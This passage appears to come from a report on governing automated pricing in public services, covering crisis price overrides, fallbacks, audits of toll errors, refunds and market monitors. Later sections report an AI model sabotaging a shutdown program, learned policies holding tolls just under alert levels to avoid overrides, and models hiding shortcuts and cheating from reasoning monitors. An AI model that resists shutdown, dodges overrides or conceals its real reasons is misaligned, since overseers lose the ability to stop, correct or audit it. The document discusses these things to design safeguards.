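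Somebody must also have the authority to act, and the rules should assign it to a named post that is staffed at all hours. In Texas, the commission ordered the price raised, but ERCOT's chief executive decided to keep it there. When lawmakers later asked who was responsible for the extra 33 hours, the answer involved a commission order, a conversation with the commission's former chair and a notice from ERCOT.

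The replacement price should be fixed in advance and not depend on anything the crisis could distort. If it is too low, suppliers may withdraw. In June 2022, after a week of very high prices, an automatic limit held wholesale electricity prices in eastern Australia at A$300 per megawatt-hour. Many generators were paying more than that for fuel, so they withdrew their offers. The market operator had to suspend the market for nine days and direct plants to run. Regulators later raised the limit to A$600.

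An override should expire automatically unless someone renews it. If the Texas order had lapsed every four hours, someone would have had to sign and justify at least eight renewals after the blackouts ended. The monitor's estimate works out to nearly $500 million of overpricing for each of the 33 hours the order remained in force after the blackouts, or about $100 million an hour on the net energy figure.

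The rules also need to specify who gets money back if the price was wrong, and by when. The commission first ordered ERCOT to correct the low prices from earlier in the blackouts, then withdrew that instruction in a second order the next day. When the monitor asked the commissioners to correct the high prices, they had one day to decide, because private contracts based on those prices were due to settle at 4 p.m. on 5 March, and they refused. D'Andrea said the commission could order repricing only if ERCOT had made an error, and he didn't think it had.

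The Supreme Court later pointed out that ERCOT's rules allow it to recalculate prices for the whole market, and that it had done so shortly before the storm. By then, ERCOT was unlikely to do it again. Alison Silverstein, a former adviser to the commission, told The Texas Tribune in 2023 that "the money is long gone".

| Part | Texas in February 2021 | Texas now |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Blackouts, but staff had to spot the low price | Blackouts raise the price automatically |
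| Authority | Split between the commission and ERCOT | A 2023 law requires a set process for emergency instructions to ERCOT |
| Replacement price | $9,000, with a faulty low cap | $5,000, then $2,000 after 12 hours |
| Expiry | No time stated | Maximum price ends with the blackouts |
| Correction | Ordered, then withdrawn a day later | Reports after 10 working days and 90 days, but no automatic repricing |

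The lack of a time limit did the most damage. The order referred to customers who were "being shed", which implies that it ended when the blackouts did, but an explicit limit would have left less room for argument. The correction rule was also missing when it was needed, and it is still the weakest part of the arrangement.

More power to intervene doesn't necessarily produce better results. In *Regulating Highly Automated Robot Ecologies*, Shen, Al Khemeiri and colleagues asked 48 students and research staff to each set tolls for 300 simulated driverless cars over 25 minutes. Some could change the tolls without limit, while others had a budget of $10.80 for changes. Traffic flowed better with the budget when the cars didn't learn from experience, but slightly better with unlimited changes when they did. The participants were not traffic engineers and each group had only 12 people, but the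 result is a reason to limit how often staff can adjust a price during an override.

### Fallback schedules and whether they work

An override needs a person, but a fallback schedule, such as the fixed toll table on Interstate 95 in Florida, can take over automatically when the AI is switched off or its data fail. A separate program can check that the AI has produced a valid price from recent data, and switch to the table if it hasn't. The check has to be separate because a crashed program can't report its own failure.

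The table can go out of date, as Alshayeb and colleagues suspected in Florida, so staff should recalculate it every few months from recent tolls. A system that assigns priority scores might fall back on the last list that staff approved, while caseworkers handle urgent new applications by hand.

A fallback can also break between emergencies, for example when a software update changes the format of a file. If it breaks at an average rate of λ times a year and staff test it every T years, repairing any fault they find, the share of time it is out of order is roughly

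λ × T / 2

because a fault goes unnoticed for half the testing interval on average. A fallback that breaks once every five years is out of order about 10% of the time with yearly tests, and less than 1% of the time with monthly ones. North American grid companies have to test their backup control arrangements every year, running on them for at least two hours. A toll agency could do the same on a quiet Sunday.

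Tests should cover the written rules as well as the software. ERCOT redesigned its market in December 2025, and its *TAC Report* (2026) describes an error in the new rules for blackouts. An earlier revision had raised some values above $5,000 without amending another clause that used them. As written, the rules would have let the price of reserves exceed the cap during a blackout, although the software already applied the correct limit. Staff found the error before it affected prices in a blackout, and a committee voted unanimously in January 2026 to recommend the correction.

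### Whether people notice in time

People are poor at watching a system that is almost always right, though responsible bodies often promise that a person will supervise the operator. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in 1993 with volunteers who performed flight-simulator tasks while an automated system monitored the engines. The volunteers caught only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it varied. Volunteers with no other tasks caught nearly all of them, so divided attention was part of the problem.

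A similar failure happened in a control room on 14 August 2003, when alarm software stopped working at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. Staff did not realise for more than an hour that they were no longer receiving alarms, and power lines were failing during that time. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

A toll that changes every five minutes produces 288 prices a day. If one in 10,000 is badly wrong, a supervisor will see a bad one about every five weeks. An alarm that wrongly flags 1% of good prices will raise about 100 false alarms for each real error, and staff will soon learn to dismiss it. It makes more sense to have software block prices that break a fixed limit and have staff review only the few cases that need judgement.

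Emergencies also leave staff with less time for routine checks. During the Texas storm, some companies failed to deliver reserves that ERCOT had paid for. Control-room staff normally record such failures by hand so that ERCOT can recover the money, but they didn't do so that week. A proposal to automate the task had been withdrawn in August 2020, partly because of its cost. In this case the commission did order ERCOT to recover the payments.

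Carrie Bivens, who led the monitor's team, objected to the $9,000 price on 18 February, while it was still in force. ERCOT's chief executive and the commission's chair heard her objection and kept the price, so the disputed 33 hours did not result from inattention. A supervisor who notices an error in time can do little without the authority to stop it, or at least to require a prompt written decision from someone who can.

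### Stopping an AI agent

Unlike a hand-written formula, a language-model agent might work around an off switch, perhaps because it treats a shutdown as an obstacle to its task. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, warned OpenAI's o3 model that it would be shut down partway through a set of maths problems. The model sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Newer models have replaced o3, and the test didn't involve prices, but it shows why an agency shouldn't rely on an agent's cooperation to switch it off.

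Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal reported that the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under the second requirement, a pricing agent would report that it had missed a speed target instead of redefining the peak hours. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027, so for now the draft is evidence of what the company wants rather than of how its models behave.

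For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act will require a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Stopping a pricing agent partway through an update may not leave the system in such a state. Suppose an agent is raising a road's maximum toll from $7 to $9 and tightening the step limit to compensate. If staff stop it between the two changes, the road is left with the higher maximum and the old, looser step limit. The settings should therefore change together or not at all, and a stop should restore the last version that the responsible body approved. It should also cancel the agent's access to the pricing system and any tasks the agent has scheduled or passed to other agents.

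Training can also weaken a manual override. If a learned policy earns no reward during an override, training will favour behaviour that avoids overrides, such as holding the toll a few cents below the level that alerts staff. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) showed that some learning methods can be made to neither seek nor avoid interruptions. A toll agency can remove much of the incentive to avoid overrides by leaving overridden periods out of the training data. It should also keep the exact alert level out of the policy's inputs and check periodically whether tolls cluster just below it.

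## Records, audits, explanations and refunds

A driver may dispute a toll months after paying it, when the agency has already retrained the model, replaced a sensor and changed the price band. To settle the dispute, the agency has to reconstruct how it set that toll. It needs records of the inputs, the model version, the settings in force, the output and any change a person made.

Suppose a driver complains about a $6.00 toll on a road where a learned policy proposes prices and a hard clip keeps them within limits. The record might look like this:

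| Part of the record | Entry for 17:10 |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 258 vehicles in five minutes on two lanes, average speed 43 miles an hour |
| Model version | Version 14, approved in March |
| Settings in force | Band $1.65 to $7.00, step limit $1.00 |
| Output | Last toll $5.00, policy proposes $7.40, clip allows $6.00 |
| Human change | None |

### Auditing one disputed toll

The auditor first checks that the car used the express lane. The toll reader logged its transponder at 17:10:20, and photographs show it in the lane. Next the auditor feeds the stored readings into version 14 and gets $7.40. The clip lowers this to $6.00, which is the last toll plus the step limit, so the calculation was right. The settings also match the ones the board approved.

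The bill is still wrong. The roadside sign's log shows that it changed from $5.00 to $6.00 at 17:10:40, 40 seconds after the billing system switched to the new price. The driver saw $5.00 and is owed a dollar. At the recorded flow, about 34 vehicles pass in 40 seconds, so this one complaint should lead to about 34 refunds and a search for every other price increase with the same delay.

Rerunning the model can't reveal a faulty sensor, because inflated readings produce the same inflated toll the second time, so the auditor also has to compare the readings with those from neighbouring sensors.

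If a policy tries out prices at random, the agency's record must also include the random numbers it used. For a priority score, the record must also include every other applicant's score at that moment, since an applicant's place depends on the whole list. An AI agent that can act on the agency's systems shouldn't be able to edit the record.

The record also has to outlast the billing process. In Maryland, tolls once took an average of 279 days to reach customers' accounts. The EU AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping the logs of high-risk systems, which would have been too short for a driver to dispute the average toll.

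### How people found the wrong tolls

On Interstate 95 in South Florida, the state charged drivers in the free lanes for using the express lanes. Hensel, a reporter for the TV station WSVN, wrote that a commuter named Greg Vella discovered this when he noticed charges of 50 cents each way. The toll cameras' photographs showed his car outside the express lane, and he recorded his drives on a dashcam in case the agency said it had no proof.

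Construction crews had narrowed the express lanes from two to one, and nobody had adjusted the toll equipment. Florida's transport department confirmed 791,000 mistaken transactions worth nearly $433,000, an average of about 55 cents each. It said it learned of the problem on 7 June, though Vella's phone records show that he began calling on 17 May. Staff first told him that other drivers could call and ask for credits, but the department had refunded everyone by 19 June.

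The pricing formula could have worked correctly throughout. Comparing the number of tolls billed at each gantry with the number of vehicles in the express lane would probably have exposed the fault within days.

Maryland's errors lasted longer. By April 2022, 74 people had complained to a fraud hotline run by the state legislature's auditors, and legislators had passed on complaints from constituents. The Maryland Office of Legislative Audits' *Data Analysis of Electronic Tolling and Customer Service Processes* (2023) describes how the auditors then obtained and searched records of more than 115 million tolls.

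One search covered the Hatem Bridge, where a $20 annual plan buys unlimited crossings, so any toll charged to a plan member is suspicious. The auditors found about 68,000 such tolls, worth $545,000. The toll authority had cancelled $110,000 of these tolls after customers disputed them, but had not looked into the other $435,000. It had identified an equipment fault in January 2021 and thought the fault lasted about a day, but the auditors found a spike in charges lasting three weeks.

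Another search was for pairs of tolls charged to the same account at the same place within six seconds. This and related tests flagged 82,847 customers. The auditors examined 65 of them and found that the authority had wrongly charged 62, either by billing one trip twice or by adding a stranger's trip to the account. Because the auditors chose the 65 by judgement, the error rate among them can't be generalised to the other flagged customers.

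The authority had concluded from its own study that errors were rare. The study covered seven days in September 2022, after the period the auditors examined, so both findings could be correct. Even if every flagged dollar was wrong, the errors came to less than 0.2% of the $702.6 million that Maryland collected in tolls in the 2022 fiscal year, which is too little for anyone watching revenue to notice.

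Public services have made much larger errors of this kind. From 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income divided evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year and claimed benefits for the other half appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while on benefits. The scheme then demanded repayment unless the person could prove otherwise, often with payslips several years old.

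| | Florida | Maryland | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | A driver | Drivers, then auditors | Recipients and their advocates |
| Time to a general correction | About a month from the first call | More than two years from the spike to the auditors' report | Nearly four years |
| Who had to prove the error | The driver, with the agency's photographs | Each customer who disputed a toll | The recipient |
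| Who got money back | Everyone affected | At first, people who complained | About 373,000 people, A$721 million in all |

In 11 of the Hatem Bridge tolls that Maryland auditors checked, the photograph was too poor to show whether the driver had mounted the transponder properly. The auditors thought the authority should have had to prove the driver's mistake before charging. That rule seems right whenever the agency holds the evidence, and it also gives the agency a reason to keep good records.

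### A $12 billion argument about a model

An error in a forecasting model is harder to prove than a double charge. The largest current dispute over whether such a model is wrong concerns PJM, the biggest grid operator in the United States, which serves 66 million people between Washington, D.C. and Ohio. Besides electricity, PJM buys capacity, which means it pays power plants to be available. A planning model simulates supply and demand hour by hour to calculate how much capacity would limit shortages to about one every ten years. PJM uses the result to draw a demand curve, which shows what it will pay at each level of supply.

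The research firm SemiAnalysis spent six months rebuilding this model from PJM's manual and public data. Its report, *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), argues that the model overstates the risk in winter. PJM counts gas plants' winter breakdowns but rates the plants at their summer output, although turbines generate more in cold, dense air. The breakdown rates also depend heavily on two old storms, and many owners have since protected their plants against freezing.

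Correcting both points would have lowered the requirement for the 2025/26 auction by 2.7 gigawatts. Nearly all the bids in that auction were low, but the last 1% rose steeply, so a small shift in demand moved the price a long way. By the rebuilt model's estimate, it would have fallen from $270 to $135 per megawatt-day, with almost the same amount of capacity bought:

$135 × 135,700 megawatts × 365 days ≈ $6.7 billion

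The next auction adds $4.9 billion, bringing the total to $11.57 billion, or roughly $175 per resident. The range for the total is $8.0 billion to $14.5 billion. The following two auctions would have hit their price caps either way.

Boswall and colleagues call their model "at best a good approximation". They had to use substitutes for data that PJM doesn't publish, assumed that bidders would not have changed their offers, and chose the share of plants to treat as protected, 50% for one auction and 60% for the next. They also have a commercial interest, since SemiAnalysis offers the live model only to clients and the detailed method only to subscribers. The general public therefore can't rerun their analysis any more easily than PJM's study.

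PJM seems not to have responded directly to the reconstruction, but it had already addressed the point about winter output. In September 2024 its market monitor estimated that summer ratings had added $2.7 billion to $8 billion to the cost of a single auction, as Utility Dive reported. PJM (2024) agreed that there might be extra winter capacity, but objected that the monitor had not checked whether power lines could deliver it, and that crediting it could shift the risk of shortages to summer and increase the requirement. PJM also calculated that the monitor's advice from a year earlier would have raised the auction's cost from $14.7 billion to $20.8 billion.

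The critics have the better case on the direction of the error. Boswall and colleagues cite PJM's own test from May 2025, in which crediting winter output lowered the required reserve margin by 1.1 percentage points. They also cite a consultant hired by PJM, who found that the model marks plants down in heat without marking them up in cold. The size of the error is much less certain. Power Magazine reports that PJM attributed a recent shift in its ratings partly to plants' better performance in stressful winters, so new evidence reaches the model, though slowly.

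Other investigators stress other causes of the high prices. Howland (2026), in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, reports that the monitor tied nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres. In *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market*, written for New Jersey's utility regulator, Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) point to obstacles outside the market that keep companies from building new plants fast enough.

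In July 2025 a PJM task force voted 178 to 54 for a correction to the winter ratings, which nobody had hidden, but a senior committee rejected it the following month. Power plant owners objected that a higher winter rating would expose them to larger penalties for underperforming in summer. Santoro distinguishes administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political ones, where officials fail to decide who should bear a cost. The PJM dispute involves both, and better records would help mainly with the administrative errors.

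### Why late discoveries rarely bring refunds

Customers are unlikely to get the $12 billion back even if the estimate is right. In August, in a dispute about data centres' demand, PJM (2026) told state legislators that rerunning settled auctions would go against established precedent. Under the Federal Power Act, a successful complaint to FERC generally brings refunds only from the date of the complaint, and for no more than 15 months.

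The law can also prevent a known error from being corrected. While running an auction in late 2022, the grid operator PJM found that it had overstated the capacity needed on part of the Delmarva Peninsula, and the federal energy regulator, FERC, let it use a corrected figure. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that this was a retroactive change to a filed rate, because bidders had already relied on the published number. Customers in that area had to pay the higher price. A responsible body that wants to correct such mistakes has to write the correction procedure into the rate before the auction opens.

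### An adjustment without a reason

A record can include every number without giving the reason for a change. In August 2026, staff at California's utility regulator, the CPUC, asked the state's grid operator, California ISO, to explain adjustments in its new day-ahead market, which also covers parts of other western states. The CPUC Energy Division's *Market Performance and Planning Forum Q3* (2026) shows how the staff checked the published data.

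California ISO added 592.5 megawatts to expected demand for one hour on 11 June and gave the reason as a shortage of one type of reserve. The staff added up that reserve across the market's three areas and found no shortage, since the market had bought 1,356.64 megawatts and the requirement was 1,356.54. A written procedure calls for extra reserves when demand exceeds 42,000 megawatts, but the forecast for that day was 37,000.

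For an hour on 4 August the adjustment was 3,590 megawatts, about four times California's ordinary requirement for that reserve. The staff considered whether California ISO had switched from covering 90% of possible forecast errors to covering 97.5%, but found it hard to see how that could make the requirement nearly five times as large. If forecast errors followed a bell curve, the switch would raise the requirement by only about half.

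The CPUC staff asked for an explanation without alleging wrongdoing, and there may be a good one. *Comments on Market Update* (Kito, 2026) records that they had already asked in May about a price of $274 per megawatt-hour for another reserve product. *CAISO's load-balancing EDAM math doesn't add up, says CPUC staff* (DiGangi, 2026) describes the August request as a call to publish the method. A short code such as "reserve deficiency" is not an adequate record of a human change. The entry should name the person or procedure behind the change, the figure that triggered it, and the calculation that led from that figure to the change.

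### What a market monitor can see and do

The regulator's staff in California worked from public data. An independent market monitor sees much more, including confidential bids, plants' costs and reported breakdowns. Under FERC's rules, monitors in American electricity markets report on market performance, recommend rule changes and refer suspected violations to FERC. They can't set a price, fine a company or order a refund.

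PJM's monitor was once a department of PJM. In 2007 its head, Joseph Bowring, told FERC that managers had interfered with his work, and a settlement moved the job to a separate company, Monitoring Analytics. The company's *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) covers each of PJM's markets and adds new recommendations. Monitoring Analytics also filed a complaint with federal regulators to stop PJM from connecting large data centres that the grid cannot supply, which Heatmap News describes in *Everyone Wants to Know PJM’s Data Center Plan*. Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (2026) reports that the monitor and state consumer advocates urged PJM in November 2026 to postpone its December auction.

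The monitor's influence has been uneven. In 2024 it recommended that PJM require all power plants to offer their capacity, after some exempt plants had stayed out of an auction. PJM disputed the accusation that owners were withholding supply to raise prices. A year later, PJM (2025) cited a filing that extended the requirement to every type of plant, but still maintained that it had seen no evidence of abuse. The monitor's advice on winter ratings, from the same 2024 report, has not been acted on. The Texas monitor also objected to the crisis price while it was in force, but could not stop it.

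Toll roads have no real equivalent. Maryland's auditors were independent and skilled, but they were brought in only after complaints, and getting usable data from the authority and its two contractors took them from March to August 2022. A toll monitor with a permanent read-only copy of the records could run the six-second test every night, and several small agencies could share one monitor.

Among public services, organ transplantation in the United States comes closest to having its allocation independently evaluated. One body runs the waiting lists, and a separate contractor maintains the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, publishes results for every transplant programme and simulates proposed changes to the allocation rules. Housing lists and home-care programmes generally have nothing similar.

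A monitor could have stronger powers. United Nations University's *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves* proposes that no automated market should start at national scale without a stress test and a named regulator who can withdraw it. Giving the monitor that power would be risky, because it would then have to judge its own interventions. A monitor that can demand a published answer within a few days, backed by a regulator that can suspend the operator, would keep monitoring separate from intervention.

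### Assessments, registers, audits and appeals

Since 2020, Canada's federal departments have had to complete an impact assessment before they use automated systems for administrative decisions. A questionnaire rates the risk from level I to level IV, and higher levels have stricter requirements, such as outside review and having a person make the final decision. A toll agency could use the same approach to decide how much testing a new policy needs.

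There is little evidence that the assessments change decisions. By 2024, departments had published only about twenty. Joanna Redden and colleagues had listed 303 automated tools in use or on trial across Canadian government, though the rule doesn't cover all of them. Each department also answers the questions about its own project, usually after choosing the software. An assessment has more force if the responsible body can't release the money until someone else has accepted the assessment.

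Public registers show which systems exist. The United Kingdom made entries in its register compulsory for central government departments in early 2024, but a parliamentary committee found only 33 records a year later. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, in *Dutch Comfort* (2021), criticised the early registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki for presenting mostly harmless systems, which could reassure the public without exposing anything contentious. A register for public prices would be more useful if it listed every model version, price band and step limit with the dates they applied, so that outsiders could check past tolls against it.

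Outside audits have the best record of finding faults, if the auditor can insist on access. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies and found that six failed basic requirements, such as controls on bias, performance or access to the system. Audits that organisations arrange for themselves have done worse. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit, but lets them decide whether their software falls under the law. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) found 18 published audits among 391 employers.

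Notice and appeal help individuals, and the Arkansas home-care rulings show how much can depend on a proper notice. But few people appeal, even when they would probably win. The US health department's inspector general reported in 2018 that private insurers running Medicare plans had reversed 75% of the refusals that were appealed, but patients and doctors had appealed only 1% of refusals. Those who appealed probably had stronger cases than average, so the figures don't mean that 75% of all refusals were wrong. They suggest that an agency shouldn't treat a lack of appeals as evidence of accuracy, and that one successful appeal should prompt a search for everyone with the same problem.

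All of these reviews can become a formality, with reviewers approving whatever reaches them. An agency can measure whether this has happened by mixing cases with known errors into the reviewers' ordinary work, without telling them which. If the reviewers catch only 10 of 50 planted errors, or 20%, the agency would do better to spend the money on automatic checks until that rate improves.

### Why an agent's reasons can't be the record

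A language-model agent can write a fluent explanation for every change it makes, but the explanation may leave out what actually led to the change, so an agency that files it as the record may not have the real reason. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether it changes the model's answer and whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models frequently fail to mention hints that demonstrably changed their answers, although models trained to reason in writing mention them more often than others. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes work in which measurements of models' internal activity showed that they often settle on an answer early and then write further reasoning that has no effect on it.

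Training can make this worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) summarises research in which reinforcement learning made models rely on shortcuts more often without a matching rise in disclosure. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which would have looked like progress to anyone who read only the reasoning, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found the same danger in a deliberate experiment, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). Under a strong penalty for writing about cheating,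 their model learned to hide its intent and often went on cheating.

A toll agency could easily repeat that mistake. If staff reject changes whenever the agent's explanation mentions revenue, and then train the agent on their decisions, it may learn to stop mentioning revenue while still pursuing it.

The written reasons are still worth keeping as leads for an investigator. The survey on reasoning models finds that these models often reveal their intentions when the cheating takes several steps to work out, but much less often when it is simple. Reclassifying a slow sensor as faulty would be simple, so the written reasons may not reveal it.

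An agency can get a better explanation by rerunning the decision with one input changed, if it has kept the inputs and the exact version of the agent. Suppose an agent raises a road's maximum toll after reading a traffic report and a memo from the toll contractor, and gives rising traffic as the reason. Because the agent's answers vary, the auditor runs the same decision 20 times with the memo and 20 times without it. If the agent raises the maximum in 18 runs with the memo and 3 without, the memo was a large part of the cause, even though the agent didn't mention it.
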